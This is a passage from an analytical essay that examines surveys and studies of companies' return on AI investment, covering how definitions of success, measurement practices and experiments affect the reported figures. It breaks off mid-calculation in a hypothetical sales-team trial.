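AI's running costs, which a count of hours saved would leave out, make the test even harder, at least for respondents who subtract them. Tinkoff and colleagues found that about 20% of organisations had limited their use of AI because of operating costs. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (2026) reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months.

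McKinsey's EBIT question counts any positive amount, so the 37% includes people who credited AI with a fraction of 1%, though *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets* (Estrada, 2026) describes the whole group as reporting a "meaningful" impact. In 2025, most of those who reported an effect put it below 5% of EBIT.

EBIT also measures how much a company gains, while ROI measures how much it gains for each dollar spent, so AI with a high ROI can add less to EBIT than AI with a low one. Suppose the customer-service company has a total EBIT of $20m. Once it counts the profit from retained customers, its AI adds $0.5m, which is an ROI of 50% but only 2.5% of EBIT. Another company with the same EBIT might spend $20m on AI and get $21m back. The $1m gain is an ROI of only 5%, but it also makes up 5% of the company's EBIT, twice the first company's share.

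### Productive people, unchanged profits

In 2026, 37% of respondents saw some effect on profit, while 80% said AI had improved their own productivity and about half said it helped them make better decisions. The productivity figure was similar across ranks, from top executives to staff who manage nobody.

The two percentages describe slightly different groups. McKinsey asked the productivity question only of people who use AI in their own work, about 1,490 of the 1,719 respondents. If nobody else became more productive, the share of all respondents who did would be about 69%, still far above 37%.

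People may still be right about their own work despite the gap. In McKinsey's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI*, Dan Tinkoff, who co-leads the firm's AI business, distinguishes between speeding up a task and redesigning the process around it. For example, an analyst at a bank may prepare a loan application in one hour instead of three. If the credit committee still meets only on Thursdays, the customer doesn't get an answer any sooner, and the bank makes no more loans and pays the analyst the same salary. To gain anything, the bank must change when the committee meets, give the analyst other valuable work, or employ fewer analysts.

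Few companies have used AI to reduce their workforce. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce the total workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had. In the July 2024 survey, respondents most often said that employees spent the time AI saved on entirely new activities, which may be worth a lot but don't reduce costs.

That earlier survey also found that cutting staff had one of the strongest links with EBIT from generative AI. This weakens the view that companies should look beyond efficiency, because a smaller payroll is an efficiency gain. Efficiency can raise profit when a company turns saved hours into lower spending. The result doesn't show whether service got worse or whether the companies later had to rehire.

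### Setting 37% against 80%

In the 2026 Wharton-GBK study, 80% of leaders reported positive returns, more than twice McKinsey's 37%. If both groups had meant money earned within the year, the figures should have been closer, since any positive financial return adds to EBIT.

Seniority can't account for most of the difference, even though Wharton and GBK's 80% is based only on leaders' answers. Top executives and senior managers made up about 72% of the McKinsey respondents who use AI at work. If the whole sample had the same mix and nobody below that level reported an effect on EBIT, only about 51% of the senior group would have reported one.

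Undecided respondents don't explain much of the gap between the McKinsey and Wharton-GBK surveys either. In 2025, McKinsey also asked whether AI had improved the organisation's profitability. Of the respondents, 36% said yes, 36% saw no effect, 2% said profitability had worsened and 26% didn't know. Excluding those who didn't know raises the yes share to 49%. In the Wharton-GBK wave that summer, 74% reported positive returns and 12% thought it was too early to tell. Excluding that 12% raises the positive share to 84%, so the gap shrinks only from 38 percentage points to 35.

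McKinsey's sample includes many smaller organisations and many countries, while Wharton and GBK surveyed large American companies. That difference could matter, although in the 2025 Wharton-GBK wave the largest companies were the least likely to report positive returns. The definition of a return probably matters more. If Wharton and GBK again accepted "major operational improvements", as they did in 2025, many of the 80% may have faster work but no extra profit. The 80% and 37% in McKinsey's own survey show how common it is for work to speed up without adding profit.

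The 37% is a better guide to how many companies make money from AI, but it still relies on respondents' estimates. A finance director can look up EBIT but usually not AI's share of it. Two survey results suggest that many of the estimates are rough. In July 2024, 17% of respondents credited generative AI with at least 5% of EBIT. In 2025, only about 6% both credited AI with that much and described its value as "significant". If the share crediting AI with at least 5% was still near 17%, most of those respondents did not consider that contribution significant.

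### What the high performers aim for

McKinsey calls the 6% "AI high performers". There were 109 in 2025 and 92 in 2026, when the share was again 6%. About four in five organisations aim for efficiency, whether or not they are high performers, but high performers are much more likely to want growth or innovation as well. McKinsey gives better customer targeting and new product features as examples of growth, and creating new businesses as an example of innovation.

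| Aim or practice | High performers, 2025 | Others, 2025 | High performers, 2026 | Others, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 84% | 80% | 78% | 82% |
| Growth | 82% | 50% | 74% | Just under half |
| Innovation | 79% | 50% | 65% | Just under half |
| Fundamentally redesigned workflows | 55% | 20% | Nearly three-quarters | About a quarter |

The 2026 edition repeats the result on growth, with a somewhat smaller gap. The share of high performers aiming for growth fell from 82% to 74%, which could be chance because there are so few of them. The drop in innovation, from 79% to 65%, is a little less likely to be chance. In both years, most high performers aimed for growth as well as efficiency, at least 66% in 2025 and at least 52% in 2026.

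These percentages show how common each aim was among companies grouped by success. A company choosing its aims needs to know how common success was among companies with each aim, which we can estimate from the group sizes. In 2025, about 10% of organisations with a growth aim were high performers, compared with about 2% of those without one. In 2026 the figures were about 9% and 3%. (They are approximate because McKinsey weights its percentages but not its group sizes.) The 2026 ratio is close to the 2.7 in the Wharton-GBK headline, but about nine in ten organisations that pursue growth with AI fall short of McKinsey's standard for high performers.

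McKinsey's result is better evidence for growth than PwC's in one respect, because it can't come from counting revenue as profit unless respondents made that mistake themselves.

The 5% threshold creates other distortions. Of two companies with $1bn of revenue, one with an EBIT of $10m needs only $0.5m from AI to reach it, while one with an EBIT of $200m needs $10m. Companies that sell AI can also reach it easily, and they will naturally say that they use AI for growth. In 2025, more than a third of the high performers put over 20% of their digital budget into AI, about five times the proportion among other organisations, so some may resemble the invented company that spent $20m to gain $1m.

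The direction of causation is as uncertain here as in the Wharton-GBK study, but McKinsey has data that could help. Of the 2026 respondents, 552 had also answered in 2025, and Tinkoff and colleagues used them to check that the two years were comparable. Among those who reported no effect on EBIT in 2025, McKinsey could test whether people with a growth aim were more likely to report one in 2026. About 340 people would qualify, roughly half of them with a growth aim. If about 15% of the 340 reported an effect in 2026, chance alone could shift the difference between the two groups by about 8 percentage points either way, so the test could detect a large advantage but not a small one.

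### Whether growth aims matter once workflows change

Redesigned workflows distinguish high performers from the rest at least as sharply as growth aims do. The same reversal shows that about 15% of organisations that had fundamentally redesigned workflows in 2025 were high performers, compared with under 4% of those that hadn't. High performers are also more likely to have committed senior leaders, rules on when a person must check AI's output, and plans to transform the business. A company with all these traits will probably aim for growth too, so the aim itself might contribute nothing to its performance.

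McKinsey doesn't compare organisations with and without a growth aim among those that have redesigned their workflows, which would settle this, but its published figures make it unlikely that redesign explains everything. If growth aims made no difference, organisations without one would be high performers at least as often as organisations that hadn't redesigned anything (3.6%), but the 2025 figure is 2.3%. That figure rests on about 20 people, so the gap could be due to chance. Even so, for redesign to explain everything, almost every organisation that redesigned its workflows would need to have a growth aim.

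If, more realistically, redesign is 20 percentage points more common among organisations with a growth aim, it would account for about a third of the growth gap in 2025 and nearly half in 2026. Leadership, spending and ambition could explain some or all of the rest.

Removing the effect of redesign could also hide a benefit of aiming for growth. A bank that wants to win customers by approving loans the same day has to rebuild its approval process, so the growth aim causes the redesign that brings the profit. A comparison limited to banks that had rebuilt the process would show no benefit from the aim, even though it prompted the redesign. But a bank could rebuild the same process just to cut costs, and the published results don't show which reason is more common.

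In 2025, Singla and colleagues analysed several practices together using relative weights analysis, which estimates how much each factor contributes to explaining an outcome when the factors tend to occur together. Of 31 variables, redesigned workflows made one of the strongest contributions to high-performer status. The report doesn't give the weights or make clear whether growth aims were among the variables, so readers can't tell whether growth aims or redesigned workflows contributed more.

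### McKinsey's interest in the answer

McKinsey sells help with the changes it recommends, and redesigning a company's workflows is a large consulting job. Tinkoff and Van der Veken both lead QuantumBlack, the firm's AI business. Even the disappointing 37% is useful to McKinsey, because a company that has bought AI and sees no profit is a promising client.

The choice of practices is more questionable than the EBIT figures. McKinsey tested management practices that match its own "Rewired" playbook for clients. Bryce Hall, who co-wrote the 2025 report, found it interesting that the ten leading practices covered all six elements of the playbook. This would be stronger evidence for the playbook if McKinsey had tested as many practices from outside it. Every practice tested had a positive link with value, which we would also expect if satisfied respondents tend to agree with any favourable description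 of their company.

According to a footnote in the July 2024 survey, the researchers compared 25 attributes with the effect of generative AI on EBIT, including workflow redesign, who oversees AI, and what happens to saved time. Together the attributes accounted for 20% of the variation in respondents' answers about EBIT (an R-squared of 0.20). The other 80% came from things the attributes didn't capture, such as industry, luck or careless estimates. Explaining 20% is respectable for a survey, but a company that followed the whole list could still have little idea what profit to expect.

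The same analysis has McKinsey's most direct evidence on measurement. Among 12 practices for introducing generative AI, tracking well-defined key performance indicators (KPIs) had the strongest link with EBIT, although fewer than one in five respondents said their organisation did so. In 2026, high performers were twice as likely as others to have a defined process for measuring what AI achieves. But a KPI can be anything from the number of employees who log in to revenue from new customers, so these findings support only measurement in general, as the IBM and PwC results do. The link is also modest. All 25 attributes together account for 20% of the variation, and workflow redesign, another of the 25, had a stronger link than tracking KPIs. Tracking KPIs can therefore account for at most half of that 20%, and probably much less.

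## Surveys on whether companies know what their AI returns

IBM, PwC and McKinsey all found that more successful companies keep better track of what AI achieves, but none of them separated growth measures from other kinds. If careful measurement of any kind is associated with better results, whether a company measures growth or efficiency may matter less than the Wharton-GBK headline suggests.

### Six stages of measurement

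The largest reported advantage for companies that measure AI comes from the Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), which surveyed 1,006 top executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. It found that 85% of organisations that formally report AI's value to boards or investors get high value from it, compared with 15% of those that neither measure nor report it. This gap of 70 percentage points is more than three times the 22-point gap in the Wharton-GBK study.

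Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, the institute's chief executive, wrote the study. They sorted organisations into six stages, and ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet* gives the results for most of them. "High value" means an executive reports getting a "great deal" of value from AI. The Stage 2 figure can be calculated from *The six-stage journey* (Srinivasan, 2026), which puts it 24 points below the Stage 3 figure.

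| Stage | How the organisation measures AI | Share with high value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs pilots without measuring them | 4% |
| 1 | Uses AI in production without assessing the results | 18% |
| 2 | Relies on a business case written before launch | 20% |
| 3 | Measures results after launch | 44% |
| 4 | Combines the results into a total | 58% |
| 5 | Formally reports AI's value to its board or investors | 85% |

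Any kind of measure counts. Srinivasan's examples include faster work in operations, fewer incidents in risk departments and better customer retention, so the stages can't show whether growth measures are better than efficiency measures.

Much of the 70-point gap also has little to do with measurement. Organisations at Stage 0 have only pilots, which rarely produce much value, measured or not. The fairest comparison is between Stages 1 and 3, because both groups use AI regularly but only one checks the results. That gap is 26 points, close to the Wharton-GBK figure.

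The share of organisations getting high value from AI rises from 58% at Stage 4 to 85% at Stage 5, the largest increase between stages. Organisations at Stage 4 already know what their AI is worth, and those at Stage 5 also report it formally. Srinivasan thinks public accountability makes the difference, but executives also prefer to report good numbers. Srinivasan puts 62% of organisations at Stage 3 or below, and 45% of all organisations get high value, which implies that roughly 22% are at Stage 4 and 16% at Stage 5. If about half of the organisations with high value in those two stages formally reported their AI's value, and only a fifth of the others did, the survey would find the same 58% and 85% even if reporting had no effect.

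Maturity could explain more of the pattern, as it could in the Wharton-GBK study. Half of the executives said their most valuable AI was analytical, such as demand forecasting, and 40% chose rule-based automation. Companies have used both for decades. Only 9% chose generative AI, which 44% called the hardest type to measure. Woerner, of MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, found that companies in the first two of four stages of AI maturity performed worse financially than their industries. This fits the maturity explanation, although stronger companies may simply adopt AI sooner.

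Srinivasan's "most actionable finding" is that 76% of organisations get high value when the chief financial officer (CFO) helps to certify it, compared with 53% when the chief information or technology officer alone is responsible. But only 2% of organisations, or about 20 of the 1,006, involve the CFO in this way. The 76% therefore has a margin of error of about 19 points, which makes it weak evidence for having the CFO help certify value.

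The institute sells advice on getting returns from AI. Its sponsor, Scaled Agile, sells training and a system for reorganising companies around AI. In their press release, they say that the rigour of measurement drives the 70-point gap, but a single survey can't establish that it does. In *Enterprises Spend Big On GenAI But Can’t Prove it’s Working*, Srinivasan asks whether executives' perception of value is "grounded in anything real". That doubt is reasonable even for companies that measure. At Stage 3, 44% report a great deal of value but only a third report a substantial positive ROI, so at least a quarter of those reporting high value don't report a substantial positive ROI.

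### When nobody knows the return

Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 respondents from organisations with at least $50m in revenue and found a similar advantage for companies that track returns. It describes high performers as companies that constantly track ROI, regularly review their AI projects, and end or shrink the weak ones. High performers reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives, while low performers didn't know the return on 29% of theirs.

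Low performers could look much worse simply because they don't know the results of some projects. Suppose 81% of projects in both groups have positive returns, but high performers know all their results and low performers know only 71% of theirs. Low performers would then report positive returns on 58% of their projects (0.81 × 71%), 23 points below high performers.

Closing weak projects can also raise the success rate. If 12 of a company's 20 projects succeed, its rate is 60%. If it closes five of the eight failures and reports only on the remaining 15, its rate is 80%. Closing them saves money, but the company has no more successful projects than before. TechInformed adds that Gartner's release doesn't define a positive return or show that the high performers' practices caused their results.

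The same survey offers little evidence of growth in particular. Among uses of AI in IT departments, the largest share of leaders (40%) reported positive returns from managing technology assets and their costs, which is an efficiency gain.

Many executives seem confident about AI returns that they can't measure well. *The AI ROI Gap*, a survey by the IT services company Infosys, covers more than 1,000 senior executives at large US companies. Two-thirds say they can't reliably measure AI's return, but only a quarter say it falls short of expectations. So at least 42% say they can't reliably measure the return but don't call it disappointing, though some of them may have no opinion.

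That result also casts doubt on what companies mean when they say they measure returns. In the 2025 Wharton-GBK survey, 72% of leaders said their organisation formally measured ROI. If the two surveys describe similar companies, at least 39% of companies have a formal measure that their executives don't consider reliable.

IT leaders are even more confident. *CIOs should beware the AI confidence trap* (2026) reports a survey by Economist Impact, the research arm of the Economist Group, in which 84% of them said AI returns were beating their original estimates. Only 43% required teams to track the impact of projects, so at least 41% reported better returns than expected without requiring anyone to track them. Some teams may track results voluntarily, but probably not all of them do.

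### Returns without a known source

A company can be right that AI is paying off without knowing which AI is responsible. In November 2026, the consulting firm Deloitte reported that some companies are finally seeing a return but lack insight into what works, according to *'The progress is real'* (Hale, 2026).

For example, an insurer might introduce a claims assistant, a sales tool and a fraud detector in the same year. Its profit rises by $5m, and the finance department can attribute only $3m of that to higher prices and fewer storms. AI may well have added the other $2m, but two of the systems could have added $3m while the third lost $1m, and a director who sees only the total has no reason to shut down the third.

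This limits the steering explanation for the Wharton-GBK gap, because measuring growth can help a company move money to better projects only if it measures each project separately. Adding revenue to a company-wide total would make the total more complete but would not show what to change.

Gartner (2026) reported in October that 44% of chief executives struggle to demonstrate financial returns from AI to stakeholders.

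### Gartner's 3%

News reports of another Gartner result from October 2026 differ on what 3% of organisations achieved. TechSpot says they exceeded their cost-saving targets through productivity gains. Kelly (2026) writes in *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* that they achieved "desired cost savings". Moore (2026) writes in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* that they met their productivity and savings goals.

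All three versions compare savings with a target, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to how many companies save money. A company that spends $2m on AI hoping to save $10m, but saves $8m, misses its target despite an ROI of 300%. The figure may reflect the targets as much as the technology, since 77% of board members expect AI to deliver productivity and cost savings.

TechSpot gives no sample size for the 3%. It mentions a Gartner survey of 297 chief human resources (HR) officers, 78% of whom said their leaders didn't agree on where AI creates value. If the 3% came from the same people, it represents about nine HR chiefs, who don't usually manage their companies' accounts.

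CV Viverito, an analyst at Gartner, concludes that companies should instead use AI for new capabilities and sources of growth. But the failure of one aim isn't evidence that this one will succeed. Gartner's results from the previous year give more support to changing how people work. In a survey of 1,973 managers, Gartner (2025) found that business units that redesigned work were twice as likely to exceed their revenue goals as those that just introduced AI and encouraged people to use it. The same release reported that only one in five AI initiatives achieved a measurable return. A separate Gartner release (2025) reported that 88% of HR leaders had seen no significant business value from AI tools.

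Staff cuts are a particularly unreliable sign of savings from AI. Srinivasan reports that more than 60% of organisations have cut or frozen hiring because they expect AI to raise productivity, while 2% have made large cuts based on gains they already have. (The institute's press release gives nearly 90% instead of 60%, but the "thirty times" in the release's title matches the ratio of 60% to 2%.) If a company freezes hiring before its AI works, its wage bill will still fall, and it may credit the AI with the saving.

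Digital Terminal's *Gartner Highlights Disconnect Between AI Savings and Business Value* reports that about 80% of companies piloting or using AI and other systems that run parts of a business autonomously have reduced their workforce. The rate is nearly the same among companies reporting high ROI and those reporting poor results. McKinsey's July 2024 survey, by contrast, found that staff cuts had one of the strongest links with profit from generative AI. Both results could be right, because Gartner and McKinsey asked about different technologies and different outcomes.

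### How a positive return can take six years to pay back

In June 2026 PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 60 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1bn in revenue, in financial services, health care and media. In each industry, 90% to 100% of the executives rated their ROI from new AI over the past 12 months as positive, and at least half expected full payback to take five to six years. Only 5% to 10% said they were getting a full return, which is one or two executives per industry if the three groups were equal in size.

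The answers are compatible because a return over 12 months can leave out what the company spent earlier. Suppose a system costs $5m to build and $1m a year to run, and brings in gains of $2m a year:

| Period | Gain | Cost | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second year only | $2m | $1m | 100% |
| First two years | $4m | $7m | −43% |
| First five years | $10m | $10m | 0% |

In the second year, an executive can truthfully report both an excellent return for the past 12 months and a payback date three years away. Other executives may call a return positive as soon as any money comes back.

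Payback takes even longer for a company that keeps expanding. If this company starts an identical project every year, each project pays for itself in five years. But the company as a whole doesn't break even until the end of the ninth year, because new projects use up the money that the old ones earn.

This may partly explain why Deloitte found shorter payback times. It asked executives about their organisation's "typical AI use case", and most said a satisfactory return took two to four years. Only 6% said it took less than a year, although companies usually expect technology to pay back in seven to 12 months.

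PYMNTS's figure of five to six years must be a forecast, because PYMNTS defines new AI as tools released since November 2022, and none of those was four years old at the time of the survey. The forecast depends on the systems lasting that long. If the company in the example has to replace its system after four years, it will have lost $1m.

PYMNTS also found that 95% of banks and insurers use new AI broadly or intensively in data and technology, but only about 30% do so in growth and revenue. This suggests that many of them would find little AI revenue if they measured growth today.

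### The effect of the definition

Surveys of chief executives can give very different results depending on how they define success. In BCG's *CEOs Are Starting to See Value from AI. Now Comes Execution*, Seppä, Berthion and colleagues (2026) report that nearly nine in ten see some cost or revenue benefit "in targeted areas". In a PwC survey published in January, 56% of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries had seen no such benefit, according to TechSpot. In BCG's survey of finance departments, about one in five reported meeting a stricter standard, an ROI of 20% or more.

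| Survey | Who answered | What counted as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS Intelligence | 60 technology executives at large US companies | Positive ROI over the past 12 months | 90–100% |
| Return on AI Institute | 1,006 top executives in 11 countries | At least moderate value | 90% |
| Seppä and colleagues | Chief executives | Some cost or revenue benefit in targeted areas | Nearly 90% |
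| Return on AI Institute | The same 1,006 executives | A great deal of value | 45% |
| PwC, as reported by TechSpot | 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries | Any cost or revenue benefit | 44% |
| BCG | Finance departments | ROI of 20% or more | About 20% |
| PYMNTS Intelligence | The same 60 executives | A full return | 5–10% |
| Deloitte | Executives | Typical use of AI pays back in under a year | 6% |
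| Gartner, as reported by TechSpot | Organisations | Savings above target through productivity | 3% |

The two PYMNTS rows are the clearest evidence that the definition of success affects the success rate, because the same people answered both questions. Changing the definition lowered the rate by at least 80 percentage points. In the Return on AI Institute's survey, changing it from moderate value to a great deal of value halved the rate. Comparisons between surveys are less certain because the respondents also differ. BCG's chief executives may have had better results than PwC's, or AI may have improved between the two surveys.

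Many companies count as successful when a survey accepts any benefit, but few do when the benefit has to reach a set amount, meet a target or arrive by a certain date. McKinsey's 37%, for any effect on profit, is in the middle of the range, and the 5% success rate implied by the MIT study's 95% failure claim is near the bottom.

The Wharton-GBK gap of 22 points is small compared with these differences, so a modest difference in what the two groups consider a "strongly positive" return could produce much of it. The next wave could reduce this problem by asking whether ROI exceeded a specific figure, such as 20%, and by including a "don't know" option.

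## Experiments and company records on AI, measurement and revenue

Surveys can't settle how much AI earns when respondents define a return so differently. Records of what people wrote, shipped and sold depend less on opinion, and experiments that assign companies or teams at random can also show what caused a result. The main experiments so far varied how companies use AI or run their factories. None varied whether companies judge AI by growth, but they do test several steps in the argument for measuring growth.

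### Much more code, a few more releases

Software development is a good place to see an efficiency measure rise without growth, because programmers leave a dated record of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used these records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Musolff teaches at Wharton, and the Knowledge at Wharton article on software that people don't use is based on this study.

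The researchers combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used its coding tools, which let them date each developer's first use of AI. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active on the same date a year earlier. Many people use AI without leaving a public trace, so a comparison group from the same year would have included hidden AI users.

Autocomplete, the oldest kind of tool in the study, suggests code as a programmer types. Supervised agents edit whole projects while the programmer watches. The table shows how much each kind of tool raised developers' output 21 to 30 weeks after they adopted it.

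| What the researchers counted | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes sent to colleagues for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 10% | 20% |

A company that judges supervised agents by commits would conclude that its developers' output had doubled. If it values commits at what they used to cost, a developer on $150,000 a year now seems to do about $314,000 worth of work. If it counts releases instead, the figure is $180,000, and if no customer wants the extra releases, the company gains nothing. The company could detect the problem without measuring revenue, by counting releases or the days a change waits for review.

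Some developers also use unsupervised agents, which work on a task independently and return a finished proposal. With these included, the total increase is about 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. These totals are sums of the effects of each kind of tool, and the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022, so no single group of developers achieved them.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the losses to human work, such as reviewing and testing, that AI has sped up much less. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They fitted it to the autocomplete results. If human effort stays the same and one stage's output grows by a factor *G*, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

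1 ÷ ∛(0.75 ÷ *G*³ + 0.25)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once gives 1.54 times as many files, and applying it four more times gives 1.09 times as many releases, close to the 1.10 in the data. Even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. Supervised agents exceeded this limit, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review.

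Developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. To gauge this effect, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Their commits rose by 23%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the 109% increase with supervised agents. Earlier field experiments on autocomplete, which avoid this problem, found gains of roughly 26%, somewhat below the 36% in this study.

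The drop between commits and releases may look steeper than it is. The release figures cover only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted AI, and these people are probably more active than average. Among the most active quarter of developers, supervised agents raised commits by 62%, not 109%, though a drop from 62% to 20% is still large. Each release may also contain more new features than before, which a count of releases would miss.

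App store data show little sign that customers have benefited. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet new apps received about as many ratings in total in 2025 as in 2024, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. People may not want the new apps or may not have found them yet. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which probably matters more to most companies in the Wharton-GBK survey.

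The developers who used agents adopted them in 2025. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in commits grew sharply when a better model came out. Current models could therefore have larger effects, and agents that review and test code well could remove some of the bottleneck.

### Start-ups that learned where to use AI

A randomised trial with 515 start-ups is the most direct evidence that changing how companies use AI can raise their revenue. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning published the results in March 2026 in *Mapping AI into Production*. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the start-ups got credits to spend on AI, access to the most capable models, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also learned more about where to use AI by studying companies that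 had reorganised their work around it, while the others attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

The start-ups with the extra lessons found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Reverse causation can't explain these differences, because the lessons were assigned at random.

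A few very successful start-ups may account for much of the extra revenue, since the gains were largest among the top tenth. If the roughly 257 start-ups in the comparison group earned an average of $10,000 each, the other group would have earned an average of $19,000 each, or about $2.3m more in total. Just ten start-ups earning an extra $230,000 each could account for that whole difference. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, also found that AI affected businesses unevenly in an earlier experiment with entrepreneurs in Kenya.

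When Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered the trial, in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, they listed the amount of revenue as one of several secondary outcomes, which makes a large difference in it somewhat more likely to be chance. The three primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, survival after six months, and an index of progress based on whether a start-up had launched a product, had customers, earned any revenue and raised investment. The registration also mentions 585 enrolled start-ups, 70 more than in the results. If struggling start-ups were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the groups would no longer be fully comparable.

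Founders who had the extra lessons wanted 39.5% less outside investment. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard treats this as proof that AI lets companies grow without a matching rise in spending. But the trial's registration defines demand for capital as what founders expected to need, and they may have later spent more. The trial also doesn't give an ROI, because higher revenue isn't profit and a company without credits would have to pay for the AI itself.

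The trial supports looking for more uses of AI, since its lessons helped founders find new ones. Measuring growth is a different step, which mainly helps a company choose among the uses it already has. If a company uses AI only to summarise meetings, careful measurement will show that AI has earned it no revenue but won't show what to try next.

Large companies may also find such lessons harder to apply. One start-up in the trial went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, after building a system that sorts potential contracts, checks compliance and prices bids. A bank with 50,000 employees would take much longer to rebuild a process, and an extra $40,000 would be too small to notice in its accounts.

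### Finance executives and company records

For established companies, the best large studies are observational. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 finance executives, run around the end of 2025 by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. Half of the companies had fewer than about 120 employees, so most were much smaller than those in the Wharton-GBK study.

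The researchers estimated AI's effect on productivity in two ways. First, they asked executives how much AI had changed output per worker, and the average answer for 2025 was a 1.8% rise. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. For example, if AI raised revenue by 3% and reduced staff by 1%, revenue per worker rose by about 4%. This method gave an average gain of 0.6%, a third of the direct answer, and for most companies the gain was zero.

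Baslandze and colleagues think revenue takes time to catch up with better work. Executives did expect the second measure to reach 1.8% in 2026, the same as their direct answer for 2025, but that was a forecast. The executives may also have overestimated how productive their staff had become.

The researchers also compared the surveyed companies by their reasons for investing in AI, holding the other reasons and the broad sector constant. Where executives rated product development as a very important reason, the gain in revenue per worker in 2025 was 0.8 percentage points higher. The difference was the same for another growth aim, reaching or serving customers better. For reducing labour costs, it was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

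This is better evidence for pursuing growth than the comparisons by PwC and McKinsey, because it separates aims that often occur together. But revenue per worker favours growth, as PwC's score does, because it counts new revenue in full and leaves out savings such as lower bills from suppliers. The aims and sectors together explain just 6% of the variation between companies in 2025. For 2026, executives who wanted more efficient production expected an extra gain of 1.0 point, nearly as much as those who wanted better products (1.2 points).

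Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, used hiring records rather than asking executives what AI achieved. They measured companies' investment in AI by how many people with AI skills each company employed. Companies that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, puts the difference at roughly one percentage point a year.

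With a gain of that size, a company with $1bn of output would produce about $10m more each year from the same resources. But the link may instead arise because productive companies find it easier to hire AI specialists. Counting specialists also misses companies that mainly buy AI by subscription. In the survey of finance executives, subscriptions, services and training made up more than half of AI spending at both small and large companies.

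Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to company-specific knowledge that staff acquire by using AI in their work. Measurement could help with this learning, but so could experienced staff who notice what works, and the hiring records can't separate the two.

### What measurement did in Indian textile plants

A classic management experiment suggests that measuring performance helps much more when managers then get help acting on the results. In *Does Management Matter?* (2011; final version 2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India and compared them with other plants. The trial did not involve AI, but it is relevant because the consultants introduced measurement in both groups.

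The trial began in 2008 with 17 firms around Mumbai, which had 28 plants between them, according to J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials. Consultants spent a month assessing how managers ran each plant. They also set up regular measurement of output, efficiency, quality, inventory and energy use. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010) explain in an early draft that the comparison plants got this month of help only because the researchers needed data from them.

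The consultants stayed in the treated plants for four more months and helped managers change how they handled factory operations, quality control, inventory, staff management and sales. For example, managers began to hold daily quality meetings and to define who was responsible for what.

This extra help cut quality defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, and raised output by 9.4%, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trial results on business growth. Productivity rose by 16.6% and annual profit by about $325,000. At the normal price of about $250,000, the consulting would have had an ROI of 30% in the first year. The exact figures are uncertain because the study included only 28 plants, and its 2011 version reported a productivity gain of 11%.

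Since both groups had the new measurements, measurement alone can't explain why the treated plants did better. Plants that got only the first month of help typically didn't adopt the more complex practices. A plant manager could therefore have a reliable count of defects and still not hold a meeting about them. This casts doubt on the idea that adding a growth measure is enough to raise returns, especially at companies like those in IBM's survey, where people often discuss decisions and then delay them.

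The measurements may still have been necessary, because a daily quality meeting is of little use if nobody has recorded the defects. The trial shows the value of four months of practical help to managers who already had the numbers. It had no plants without measurement for comparison, so it cannot show how much the measurements themselves contributed.

Most of the consultants' measures, such as defects, inventory and energy use, were also closer to efficiency than to growth, yet the treated plants became more profitable. A company that acts on good efficiency measures can evidently do well. If the Wharton-GBK gap reflects a real effect of measurement, part of it may come from companies that use weak efficiency measures, such as estimated hours saved, and don't act on the results.

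### A sales tool for randomly chosen teams

A company can run its own trial without researchers or consultants. Suppose a company has 100 sales teams and wants to know whether an AI tool that suggests which customers to call is worth buying. It gives the tool to 50 randomly chosen teams for a year. Licences, training and managers' time cost $20,000 per team.

| Average revenue per team | Teams with the tool | Teams without it |
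|---|---|---|
| Year before the trial | $2.00m | $2.00m |
| Year of the trial | $2.20m | $2.12m |
| Increase | $200,000 | $120,000 |

The teams without the tool show what would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because the economy grew or a rival closed. The tool therefore added about $80,000 of revenue per team, not $200,000. At a margin of 30%, the profit is $24,000, and the ROI is:

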